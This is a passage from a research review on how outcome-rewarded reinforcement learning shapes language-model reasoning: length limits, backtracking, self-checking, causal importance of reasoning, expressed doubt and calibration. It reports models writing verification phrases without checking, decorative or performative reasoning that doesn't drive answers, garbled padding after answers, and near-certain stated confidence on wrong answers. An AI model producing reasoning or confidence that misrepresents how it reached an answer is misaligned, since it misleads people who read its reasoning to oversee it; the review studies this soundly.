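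They then divided their own traces by how often each one ran code. One group of models learned from 22,000 traces with at most one run, another from 37,000 with at most five, and a third from 4,000 with at least nine. During RL, each model's use of code stayed close to that of its examples, but length did not. The models that had learned from the most code-heavy traces soon wrote much shorter responses. These models also had the highest entropy and the best accuracy on AIME 2025, despite having the fewest examples. However, traces with at least nine runs probably came from harder problems, which may explain part of the benefit.

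As in Kang and colleagues' study, the score after SFT was a misleading predictor of the score after RL. On AIME 2025, the final 4-billion-parameter model's score fell from 72.7% to 54.6% after SFT, then rose to 85.0% after RL.

### Token limits and length penalties

The final ASTER model was trained in two stages, with limits of about 18,000 and 32,000 tokens. Responses became shorter in the first stage and longer in the second. Before the second stage, Zhang and colleagues also removed problems that the model always solved, so harder problems may account for some of the increase in length.

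A length limit favors shorter responses because a response that is cut off usually gets no reward. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time when it finishes, regardless of length, but 30% of its responses hit the limit. Its overall accuracy is 42%, and it can reach 60% just by writing less. The first premise of the persistence argument therefore fails in such a run.

Raising the limit removes some of this pressure. Tang and colleagues found that responses were nearly twice as long with a limit of 32,000 tokens as with 16,000, but the reward was only slightly higher. When they loosened the rule about how a response had to end, their model began adding endless garbled text after its answer. This padding didn't improve the reward, and it couldn't have helped the model find an answer it had already given. The problem went away when they gave credit only to responses that ended properly.

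Developers can also penalize length directly, with a reward of R − λT, where T is the number of tokens and λ is the penalty per token. At a λ of 0.0001, another 1,000 tokens increase the expected reward only if they raise the chance of a right answer by more than 10 percentage points. Training with this penalty is no longer outcome-only RL, so a short style that persists through it is not evidence for the persistence argument.

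The effect of a length penalty also depends on which answers it applies to. *Residual Advantage* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a length penalty that applied only to correct answers. In a single run, correct answers stayed below about 4,000 tokens, while wrong ones grew to between 9,000 and 12,000, close to the limit.

RL can keep reasoning short without a length penalty, and it can shorten reasoning too much. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) trained models to answer questions about recordings. With plain GRPO, responses shrank almost to nothing. A method that also rewarded the quality of the reasoning and penalized length kept response length stable, but without the penalty, responses grew without limit.

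## Self-checking phrases and real checking

The redundancy test that Zhai and colleagues used counts every check that finds no mistake as padding, though some of those checks could have caught one. A real check is a step whose result could change what the model does next. The wording doesn't show which checks are real, because a model can write "Let me verify" without doing one. RL on answers can favour real checks, because catching a mistake turns a wrong answer into a right one, but it favours the phrase only when the phrase accompanies a real check.

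*How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a model using a self-checking phrase without checking its work. The trace comes from Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with the four arithmetic operations to reach a target. The model subtracts 48 from 981 to get 933 and, without comparing the result to anything, writes, "This matches the problem statement. This is the solution." It then gives the answer 51 − 36 × 36 − 57 − 48 − 27, which uses 36 twice and equals −1,377.

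The reverse is also possible. This invented trace is for a puzzle with the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 and the target 32:

> (30 − 25) × 4 + 3 = 23. (30 − 25) × 3 + 4 = 19. (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32.

A model that regularly moves on from results like 23 and 19, and stops when it reaches the target, is checking its work, even though a script that counts checking phrases would find none here.

### Teaching the habit before RL

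In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) investigated why the same RL helps some models much more than others. They used PPO to train two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown. A correct answer earned 1 point and a correct format earned 0.1. Both models started with low scores. At around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and more accurate. Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%.

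The researchers had GPT-4o-mini count four behaviours in the models' responses:

- verification, or checking a result, for instance against the target
- backtracking, or dropping an approach after seeing that it fails
- subgoal setting, or breaking the problem into intermediate steps
- backward chaining, or working from the target back toward the given numbers

Before RL, Qwen used all four behaviors more often than Llama. Qwen verified and backtracked more as it improved, while Llama rarely did either at any point. Greater size alone didn't bring Llama up to Qwen's level, since a 70-billion-parameter Llama still backtracked very little.

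Two models from different companies differ in many ways, so this comparison can't show that the behaviours caused the improvement. Gandhi and colleagues therefore added the behaviours themselves. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet solve Countdown puzzles using only specified behaviours, and fine-tuned the base models on 1,000 of its traces at a time, which they call priming. They then ran the same RL as before. For Llama, the results were:

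| Priming traces | Result after RL |
|---|---|
| All four behaviours | Score at least as high as unprimed Qwen's; more backtracking and verification, less subgoal setting and backward chaining |
| Backtracking with subgoal setting, or with backward chaining | Large improvement; the paired behaviour persisted |
| Backtracking alone, or with verification | Large improvement |
| All four behaviours, but only wrong solutions | Same score as with correct solutions |
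| No reasoning | About 30–35%, like unprimed Llama |
| Placeholder text as long as the real traces | About 30–35%, like unprimed Llama |

The placeholder traces show that writing more was not enough for Llama. Priming with no reasoning even harmed Qwen, which stopped exploring the behaviours it had started with.

The wrong-solution result shows that the examples needn't end in a right answer, but not that real checks are unnecessary, because a failed Countdown search can still contain many sound checks. A trace still demonstrates checking if it reaches 28, notes that 28 isn't the target of 32, tries something else and finally gives up or makes a mistake.

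RL did not directly reward any of the four behaviours, yet it changed how common they were. This contradicts the persistence argument's second premise, that a trait is unrelated to correctness. The fate of a behaviour also depended on which others the model had learned. Subgoal setting and backward chaining declined when the model had learned all four behaviours, but each persisted when the model had learned only that behaviour and backtracking. Perhaps both are useful but less so than verification, and a response limited to 1,024 tokens may not have room for all of them. Whatever the reason, a developer who sees a habit survive RL with one set of examples can't assume that it will survive with another.

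Late in training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" but kept checking its results. It began to try one combination after another until it found the right one, without commenting on the failures, much like the invented trace above. A count of verification phrases would have recorded this as a decline in checking.

Priming on Countdown traces might teach a model only how to play Countdown, so Gandhi and colleagues also tried more general text. In a sample of 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web pages, they found few instances of backtracking or verification. They selected documents that showed the target behaviours and had a larger Qwen model rewrite them as questions with reasoning and answers. After further pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of this material, Llama did about as well as Qwen under RL and kept using the behaviours throughout.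 It improved little when the pretraining used an equal amount of similarly formatted text with few of the behaviours.

### How much backtracking the examples need

Cai and colleagues varied the amount of backtracking in the examples. They used Countdown, Sudoku and Arc-1D, in which the solver infers a rule from examples and applies it to a row of coloured cells. For Countdown and Sudoku, a search program found a solution and then inserted a set number of detours. In each detour, the trace takes a wrong branch, returns to the last sound decision and continues from there. The researchers fine-tuned models on these traces and then trained them with RL, giving 0.9 points for a correct answer and 0.1 for the format, with no KL penalty. These are the scores for Qwen2.5-7B after RL:

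| Backtracks per example | Arc-1D | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 38.6% | 11.8% |
| One | 92.1% | 59.4% | 20.8% |
| Two (five for Sudoku) | 89.3% | 57.7% | 32.1% |
| Three (ten for Sudoku) | 91.4% | 31.4% | 28.0% |

A Qwen model and a Llama model, each with 3 billion parameters, also did best with no backtracks on Arc-1D and one on Countdown. On Sudoku, the small Qwen model scored 28.9% with five backtracks but 0% with one or ten, which looks more like unstable training than a smooth peak at five. The researchers conclude that harder problems need more backtracking in the examples. Three puzzles are too few to establish a general rule, but the results show that more backtracking isn't always better.

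RL also changed how often the model backtracked compared with the examples. After RL, the small Qwen model's outputs on Countdown averaged 109 tokens when the examples had no backtracks and 796 when they had one. A single detour takes only a few dozen tokens, so RL had probably turned the one demonstrated detour into a much longer search.

A follow-up on ordinary mathematics problems is less convincing. A 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 25.7% after learning from solutions with one backtrack and 20.8% after learning from solutions with none. But the solutions without a backtrack were the dataset's own reference solutions, while a much stronger model had rewritten the others to insert one, so the gain could come from the rewriting.

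Without examples, RL mostly produced reasoning that went straight to an answer. On Countdown the model did correct itself, but often by redoing the whole calculation instead of finding the mistake. In one such trace, with a target of 194, it compares each result with the target and correctly rejects it. These checks are real, but the model also retries some combinations it has already ruled out. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026), a theoretical study, also finds that RL is especially useful for models that can already backtrack.

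Cai and colleagues came close to testing whether examples with the phrases alone would have worked as well. They shuffled their best traces so that each puzzle appeared with the solution to a different one. Every trace still had the right format and wording, but its checks were unrelated to the puzzle it was paired with. RL then produced almost no improvement on Countdown and Arc-1D, and progress stopped after 60 to 80 updates. The model that wrote "This matches the problem statement" about the number 933 had learned from these shuffled traces.

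By contrast, when the researchers used traces in which the model had worked on the right puzzle but reached a wrong answer, RL worked about as well as with correct traces on nearly every task. Together with Gandhi and colleagues' wrong-solution result, this suggests that RL's success depends on whether the reasoning in the traces addresses the problem. However, shuffling probably does more harm than empty checking phrases would, because it teaches the model to ignore the question. A cleaner test would keep each solution with its own puzzle and replace only the checks with empty phrases.

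### How often a check changes the answer

While those experiments used small models and puzzles, *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined eight finished reasoning models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, some trained with RL and some by distillation. The study collected 3,427 responses from each model to problems from five mathematics benchmarks. A language model marked every place where a response stated a possible answer. The study treated the text between one stated answer and the next as a reflection, and recorded whether the answer had changed.

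More than 90% of reflections kept the same answer or reached another correct one. In most cases, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflections used between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easier problems. Mistral's Magistral Small stated an answer 9.3 times per response on MATH-500 but 3.9 times on the harder AIME 2024.

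The 2% figure understates how well the checks worked, because most first answers were correct and left nothing to repair. Dividing each model's gain by its share of wrong first answers shows that reflection repaired between about 7% and 19% of them, after subtracting any correct answers it changed to wrong ones. For Qwen3-8B, accuracy rose from 81.2% at the first answer to 84.7% at the end, which is 3.5 of a possible 18.8 points. When Kang, Deng and colleagues stopped this model at its first answer, it used 30% fewer tokens but lost 3.8 points, and 5.8 on AIME 2025.

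Researchers compared two models with their versions before RL. RL raised the accuracy of first answers by 7.7 points in the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.6 points in the 32-billion-parameter model. It raised the gain from reflection by only 0.1 and 0.3 points, respectively. So RL improved first answers but barely helped the models correct wrong ones.

A short calculation shows why this might happen. *Confident First, Reflective Second* (2026) analyses models that answer, reflect and answer again. Let a be the probability that the first answer is right, ρ the probability that reflection fixes a wrong one, and δ the probability that it breaks a right one. Final accuracy is then

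$$a(1-\delta) + (1-a)\rho = \rho + a(1-\rho-\delta)$$

If a is 0.8, ρ is 0.15 and δ is 0.01, reflection adds about two points, as it did for many of these models. Raising a by one percentage point then raises final accuracy by 0.84 points, while raising ρ by one point adds only 0.2, because only a fifth of the first answers are wrong. The average outcome reward therefore rises about four times as much from an improvement in first answers as from an equal improvement in repair.

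When reflection starts out harmful, the gains from RL can come from improving reflection rather than first answers. In the paper's own experiments on questions about video, reflection initially spoiled more answers than it fixed. RL on outcomes reversed this, while the accuracy of first answers stayed flat. This is the opposite of what Kang, Deng and colleagues found, but it fits the same formula. If 60% of first answers are right, lowering δ by one point adds 0.6 points to final accuracy, because reflection spoils fewer of those right answers. The formula doesn't show which of these quantities is easiest for a model to improve, and that may matter as much as the size of each one's effect.

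SFT didn't improve repair either. Kang, Deng and colleagues built five sets of examples from the same 6,000 problems, with the share of examples that included a successful correction ranging from none to all. After a wrong answer, the chance that a student's next answer was right stayed between 5.0% and 5.9% for Llama and between 3.6% and 4.6% for Qwen, with no upward trend. Examples with more reflection of any kind did improve the students, but mainly by making their first answers more accurate. When traces from Qwen3-8B contained six stated answers instead of one, final accuracy rose by about four points, but only 0.3 points of that came from reflection. The researchers suggest that the longer traces helped by showing students several ways to solve each problem.

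A model can check its work many times before it first states an answer. *First Try Matters* counts all of that checking as part of the first attempt, so some of the improvement it credits to better first answers could come from better checking. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied these earlier checks in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, using GPT-5 to sort the reflective steps of four reasoning models into "rethinks", which change the approach, and "rechecks", which go over a result already obtained. In Qwen3-8B, 40% to 58% of reflective steps were rechecks, depending on the benchmark. About 85% to 95% of the rechecks only confirmed the existing result.

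So roughly one recheck in ten finds an error, which may well justify the extra tokens if an early mistake would ruin everything after it. But the models didn't seem to recheck at the right times. Long and colleagues also found the largest share of reflective steps on MATH-500, the easier benchmark. They then built a system that looks up similar past checks and prompts the model to move on when those rarely found anything. It cut tokens by up to 20.3% without lowering accuracy. These results support the idea that a student model learns which steps a teacher takes more easily than when to take them, and suggest that answer rewards don't fully correct the timing.

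### Checks that the model ignores

A check that confirms the answer may still be real if it would have caught an error. To find out whether a model's check would do so, an experimenter has to introduce an error and see whether the check catches it.

In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) slightly changed the numbers in a model's reasoning to test whether each step affected its answer. They altered one step at a time and measured how much the probability of the model's original answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact, to see whether the step was needed, and once with those steps altered too, to see whether the step could lead the model to the answer without their support. A step's score is the average size of these two effects. They call a step decorative if its score is at most 0.005, an average shift of half a percentage point or less in the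 answer's probability.

On problems from the MATH benchmark, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi K2.6 were decorative, as were nearly 60% of those written by the smaller Qwen3.6-35B. Some of these decorative steps were self-checks. In one example, the researchers corrupted the numbers before a check but left the check itself correct, and the model ignored the check and gave a wrong answer. In another, where the check looked just as genuine, the model followed it and recovered the right answer.

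Most decorative steps were ordinary calculations, so this problem isn't specific to checking. Some steps may score low because another step contains the same information, so changing only one of them has little effect. But when the researchers removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps, a model kept most of its accuracy, so many of those steps were unnecessary even as a group. The researchers could also make a model use a check it would otherwise have ignored by adjusting its internal activations, so the model was evidently able to use the check.

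*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) examined 1,704 steps, from 314 responses, that its method had flagged as confabulated. The model's preferred answer did not change during any of these steps, and in 90.1% of them the probability of that answer hardly moved. This supports the method's judgment of the steps it flagged, but it doesn't show what share of all self-checks are empty.

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that some of this language is meaningful. The researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict a model's final answer from its internal activations while it was still reasoning. On fairly easy multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the probes could often identify the final answer of DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120b long before a reader of the text could. On the harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond, the probes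 and a reader became able to identify R1's answer at about the same pace. The difference between the two tests was smaller for gpt-oss.

Backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost only in responses where the probe's prediction shifted a lot. The researchers take this as a sign that such moments reflect real uncertainty, but they found inconsistent evidence on whether the shift happens at the same step as the words. A hard question could cause both large shifts and more frequent use of "wait", even if the two are largely unrelated.

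These findings are easier to reconcile if backtracking and rechecking are separate habits. A model that abandons an approach has usually met some difficulty. A model that recalculates a result may do so routinely, and Long and colleagues found that this habit was most dominant on easy problems. None of these three studies compared a model before and after RL, so they can't show whether RL made its checks more or less real.

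### Whether the answer depends on the reasoning

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, made that comparison for whole traces. They used two measures. Causal importance tests whether cutting the reasoning short, as in Zhai and colleagues' redundancy test, changes the answer. For a trace of T tokens, let p_k be the probability that the model gives to its full-trace answer when stopped after the first k tokens, and p_T the probability after the full trace. The measure is

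$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}\big(p_k, p_T\big)$$

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, here between two yes-or-no distributions with those probabilities. If the model is as sure of its answer at the first token as at the last, CIR is 0. If p_k is 0.1 for the first half of the trace and 0.95 for the rest, each cut in the first half contributes about 0.43 and each later one nothing, so CIR is about 0.22.

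Sufficiency tests whether a reader can recover the answer from the reasoning alone. The researchers deleted the stated answer from the trace and had GPT-4o-mini work out an answer twice, first with the question and then without it. The trace scores 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. A trace can pass with some steps missing, so a high score is only weak evidence that the reasoning is complete, but a low score means the reasoning is too vague to follow without the question.

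The two measures can disagree. A model might settle on its answer and then write out a complete solution that a reader could follow but the model didn't need. Or it might depend heavily on notes that nobody else can interpret.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with outcome-based RL on each of 40 puzzle-like tasks. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks, and sufficiency fell on 17. Causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18 of the 40 tasks. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. In a matrix-transformation task, accuracy improved while the reasoning shrank to a general plan without the intermediate matrices.

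Extra checks at the end of the reasoning probably aren't the main reason causal importance fell. Such checks do lower CIR, because every token written after the answer is settled contributes zero to the sum. Doubling the length of the trace above with confirmations would halve its CIR to 0.11, even though the original reasoning mattered as much as before. But the researchers found that causal importance tended to rise on tasks where the reasoning got longer, which is the opposite of what such padding would cause.

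The starting point mattered. Across the 40 tasks, the rank correlation between the values before and after RL was 0.40 for causal importance and 0.62 for sufficiency. To test whether better examples would help, the researchers chose eight tasks where both measures had ended near zero. They fine-tuned the model on a few traces by OpenAI's o3-mini, training it on the reasoning but not on the final answer, and then ran RL. The approximate averages at the end were:

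| Traces used for SFT | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

During RL, both measures kept rising in the models that had seen examples but fell in the model that hadn't. The same reward had opposite effects on the reasoning depending on what the model had learned first, much as it did for Llama with and without priming. Adding either measure to the reward also raised both and left accuracy about the same, but the training was then no longer outcome-only RL.

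The researchers caution that many of these tasks may not need written reasoning at all. They trained a second set of models to answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, these models were about as accurate as the ones that reasoned, and on average about 5 points better. Where at least one measure was high, reasoning raised accuracy by 18 points. Low causal importance is not a defect in a model that can do the task without written reasoning, but a person who reads the reasoning to learn how the model reached its answer would still be misled.

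The caveat doesn't explain everything, because on the eight tasks with near-zero scores, the larger sets of examples also raised final accuracy from about 30% to between 50% and 63%. There seems to have been useful written reasoning for these tasks that RL alone hadn't found. Part of the gain may come from knowledge of the tasks passed on through o3-mini's traces.

### Right answers with the wrong reasons

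A model that doesn't rely on its reasoning may have memorised the answers. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied RL with very few problems, with partly wrong answer keys, or with rewards based on the model's own confidence or most common answer. When they trained on only eight mathematics problems, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model came close to its maximum reward within 55 steps, while Qwen2.5-1.5B took 170. But Llama's score on MATH-500 had risen by only 10.8 points, compared with 32.1 for Qwen.

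A language model judged whether the reasoning in each response was consistent with the answer and sufficient to justify it. Among correct responses to the mathematics problems, Llama's reasoning met this standard much less often than Qwen's. Llama's responses were also more varied, so a lack of exploration doesn't explain its poor results. Much of this variety was in reasoning that didn't support the answer.

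The runs with wrong answer keys support the same conclusion. The researchers replaced the correct answers to some problems with the model's own most frequent wrong answers. Llama's training reward rose almost equally fast however many answers they replaced, up to 90%. If its answers had depended on sound reasoning, the wrong ones should have been harder to learn. But the model already tended to give those wrong answers, which would have made them easier to reinforce.

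To fix this, the researchers fine-tuned the Llama base model on 43,500 mathematics problems before RL, using either full reasoning traces or only the final solutions. After training on the traces, the model's reasoning supported its answers more often. Unlike training on solutions alone, training on traces also slowed the rise in training reward and improved performance on new problems when there were only eight training problems or when the reward came from the model's most common answer. When 70% of the answer key was wrong, the traces were enough only if the model had also been pretrained further on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text.

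The judge in this study read only the text, so its verdict is closer to a measure of what Yu and colleagues call sufficiency than of what they call causal importance. A model could learn from the traces to write a convincing justification for an answer it had already reached. The improvement on new problems makes this less likely to be the full explanation, but cutting these models' reasoning short would test it more directly.

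## Expressed doubt and admitting ignorance

A model can express doubt while it reasons, state its confidence in its answer, or reply "I don't know" instead of answering. A reward for correct answers affects each of these differently. Doubt during reasoning can change the answer and therefore the reward, while a confidence figure stated after the answer can't change either. Replying "I don't know" earns nothing on any problem that has an answer.

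The same kind of training seems able to make a model sound less sure while it reasons and more sure at the end. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO while its long "thinking" mode was off, and it began to write many more words like "maybe". Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, also applied GRPO to Qwen3-8B with thinking off, and its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. These results come from separate runs on different mathematics problems.

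### Counting words of doubt

Kim, Luo and colleagues counted ten epistemic markers, words that signal doubt or rechecking: "wait", "hmm", "perhaps", "maybe", "actually", "alternatively", "seems", "might", "likely" and "check". They based the list on expressions of doubt that GPT-5 had picked out in 9,600 traces from eight models. The count is only a proxy for doubt, because words like "check" and "likely" often appear where there is none. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was distilled from R1, uses about 180 markers per response, but GPT-5.4 counted only about 21 expressions of doubt per response.

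The researchers gave this model 100 problems that it usually got wrong, and varied what else it could see. The last column here divides the average number of markers by the average length:

| What the model saw besides the problem | Accuracy | Tokens | Markers | Markers per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| A solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
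| Its own earlier response, written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| The full solution | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

When the model could see the full solution, it wrote about a twentieth as many markers. Most of that drop came from the responses being a seventh as long, but the rate of markers also fell by a factor of three.

Next, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 800 of its own correct responses. When it had written them without help, its score on AIME 2024 fell only slightly, from 54.8% to 51.0%. When it had written them with the full solution in view, its score fell to 20.2%, and its score on the easier MATH500 fell from 92.2% to 65.5%. So training on correct traces can make a model much worse. But the confident traces written with the solution in view averaged about 2,000 tokens, compared with about 12,000 for the others, so the missing doubt may not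 have caused the drop. The model also had the answer in front of it, like Kimi K3 in the chemistry study, so its traces don't show a student how to search for one.

A companion paper avoids the second problem. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, told models to reason without expressing doubt, but didn't show them the solutions. They then fine-tuned each model on 800 of its own correct traces:

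| Model | AIME 2024 problems solved before, out of 30 | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 5 | 1 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 5 | 3 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 15 | 9 |
| R1-Distill-32B | 24 | 13 |

The first three models each solved only two to four fewer problems. The R1 students solved six and eleven fewer, which is harder to attribute to chance. But telling a model not to express doubt probably also makes it write and recheck less, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the words either.

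Models can learn the habit of expressing doubt as quickly as they can lose it. When the researchers fine-tuned models on 800 traces that contained "wait" 77 times on average, the AIME scores of three Qwen models rose by a factor of up to 2.6. Some other models got worse. Before training, these models had given words like "wait" and "alternatively" much lower probabilities, which the researchers suggest kept them from learning the habit properly.

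### What answer rewards do to doubt

Kim, Luo and colleagues found that GRPO lowered the number of markers in Qwen3-8B with thinking on, which had the most before RL. It raised the number slightly in R1-Distill-7B, which had fewer, and a great deal in Qwen3-8B with thinking off, which had the fewest. Accuracy on new problems stayed about level for Qwen3-8B with thinking on and rose by one or two points for R1-Distill-7B. For Qwen3-8B with thinking off, it rose by about 36 points on AMC 2023, another mathematics contest.

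This looks like the convergence in hedging that Nguyen and colleagues saw on image problems, and it may likewise mean that RL moves a model toward the amount of doubt that suits the task. But length moved the same way in all three cases, so the change in markers may only reflect the change in length. The variety of training problems also mattered. With thinking off, GRPO on 512 problems raised the marker count more than GRPO on a single problem did, perhaps because a model that sees the same problem repeatedly soon stops being unsure about it.

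To test whether doubt itself helps, the researchers penalised the markers during GRPO. Wherever R1-Distill-7B wrote one, they replaced the token's advantage A with

$$\tilde{A} = \min(A,\, -0.5)$$

In the worksheet example from the first section, this rule changes the advantage of the "wait" in the correct response from +1.73 to −0.5. The "wait" in the wrong response keeps its advantage of −0.58, so both now make the word less likely. The rule also makes markers less likely in groups where every response is right, for which GRPO would otherwise make no update.

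The model's responses became shorter and its performance fell. The researchers take this as causal evidence that suppressing doubt does harm. It is good evidence that penalising these ten words does harm, but it doesn't separate the effect of doubt from that of length, because the penalty reduced both. Models also tend to switch approaches at "wait" and "alternatively", so a model that avoids these words may stop searching early, whether or not the doubt was informative. A fairer comparison would add a run with a length penalty tuned to give equally short responses, and could add another that penalises ten equally common neutral words.

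The researchers checked for general drift in vocabulary by comparing the markers with the average word. The markers' frequencies changed up to 30 or 40 times as much. But most words are rare and their frequencies can hardly change, while the frequency of a common word like "so" would shift a lot if responses got longer or shorter.

A model that expresses more doubt doesn't always reason better. In *Teach Yourself Where to Look*, Arib, Akter and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with a form of self-distillation in which a copy of the model that could see the solution guided each token. Markers of doubt rose by 70.9%, while average accuracy on four contests fell from 46.8% to 42.4%. Their own version, which also guided the model's attention to earlier text, increased accuracy to 50.8% with only 4.4% more markers. The difference in markers between the two versions remained after they adjusted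 for length. Neither version used an answer reward.

### Why writing doubt down might help

The companion paper has a theory about this. A model can go wrong without writing anything that looks wrong, and then nothing in its text prompts a correction. An expression of doubt gives the later tokens something to respond to. Suppose that the model voices doubt at each step with probability at least ρ, and that each expression of doubt lowers its uncertainty about the answer by at least δ. Suppose also that no other step raises the uncertainty. Then the expected number of steps before the uncertainty falls from H₀ to η is at most

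$$\frac{H_0 - \eta}{\rho\,\delta}$$

If the model starts with 2 bits of uncertainty, expresses doubt in 1% of its tokens and removes 0.05 bits each time, its uncertainty should fall to 0.1 bits within 3,800 tokens on average.

The theorem assumes that voicing doubt is informative, which is most of what it is meant to explain. It is also about how certain the model becomes, and a model can become certain of a wrong answer.

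The experiments are more persuasive. Kim, Luo and colleagues took failed attempts by two Qwen3 base models, cut them off at various points, added a short phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" and let the models continue. About 15% of the attempts then reached the right answer. When the researchers cut an attempt at 90% of its length and added nothing, it almost never recovered. They used only failed attempts, though, so they couldn't measure how often the same phrase would turn a correct attempt into a wrong one.

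Much of the doubt that reasoning models express is misplaced. In four of these models, GPT-5 judged the occasions on which a model questioned its work without any visible error. The work was wrong only 24% of the time on average, ranging from 15.8% for Qwen3-14B to 37.3% for R1-Distill-7B. Doubt that is misplaced three times out of four can still be worth expressing if it takes only a few dozen tokens and rarely leads the model to abandon a right answer.

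### Confidence stated with the answer

When RL rewards only the answer, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, whether the model says it is 60% or 99% sure. By the persistence argument, RL should therefore leave stated confidence unchanged.

A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. The usual measure of failure, the expected calibration error, sorts N answers into bins B_m by stated confidence and averages the gaps:

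$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\big|$$

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and no KL penalty. The task was to answer questions from a set of paragraphs, some of which lacked the information needed. They compared a plain answer reward with one that also scored calibration:

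| Training | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error, trained task | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration error, six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Answer reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Answer and calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

After training with the answer reward alone, the model apparently claimed near certainty about everything. If a model is overconfident in every confidence bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error, which gives 0.93 before training and 1.00 after it, both on the trained task and on the other tests. Calibration error rose on the other tests and fell on the trained task, apparently only because more of the model's answers on that task were right. After training, the model was also no more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

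The researchers asked for a confidence figure only when testing this model, so no update acted on such figures directly. The change must have resulted from something else that RL altered, which goes against the persistence argument's fourth premise.

Ma and colleagues explain overconfidence with a theorem that the best policy under an answer reward puts all its probability on one correct response. Their proof shows only that such a policy is among the best. Any mixture of correct responses earns just as much, so the reward doesn't require certainty. GRPO may still narrow the mixture, as Huang, Xu and Li proved, but choosing from fewer responses is not the same as stating high confidence in them.

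### Paying for honest confidence

The calibration reward that Damani and colleagues used subtracts a penalty called the Brier score. If q is the stated confidence and c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model's stated confidence is q, the expected reward is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q². Its derivative with respect to q is 2(p − q), so the reward is highest when q = p. For an answer that is 60% likely to be right, the expected reward is 0.36 if the stated confidence is 60%, but only 0.20 if it is 100%.

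If the model states its confidence honestly, its expected reward is p², so it still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. With a logarithmic penalty, however, an honest 60% would give an expected reward of about −0.07, and the model could do better by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero.

Prompting was a poor substitute for the reward. When the researchers told the model trained only on answers to analyse its uncertainty first, its calibration error on the trained task fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

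Studies disagree on whether training for calibration lowers accuracy. Ma and colleagues found that the combined reward lowered mathematics scores, and argue that the two goals conflict whenever a model is overconfident. Responses with high stated confidence are also more often right, so pushing confidence down makes good responses less likely. They avoid this by rewarding the reasoning tokens for correctness and the confidence tokens for calibration. But Damani and colleagues saw a loss of less than one point. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, tested the same combined reward on Qwen3-8B, and the model scored slightly higher on mathematics than with the answer reward alone (65.3% against 64.2%). So the conflict may slow training in some runs, but it seems avoidable.

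A bigger obstacle is how the model already states its confidence when reinforcement learning begins. Wang, Luo and colleagues found that three recent models gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, and gave high confidence to wrong answers too. The calibration reward lowered Qwen3-8B's calibration error, but the model kept using a handful of values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on one mathematics benchmark than on another, yet its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) also reports that models give right and wrong answers the same few confidence values, even after training for calibration.

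The reason is much the same as for the opening phrases that survived RL in an earlier section. If the model states the value c_i with probability π_i, and u_i is the expected reward for stating it, the gradient on that value's score in the output layer is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - \bar{u})$$

where ū is the average reward over all the values. A figure that the model states once in a thousand responses gets a push of at most 0.001, even if it is the best one. A habit can therefore persist under RL although the reward actively opposes it.

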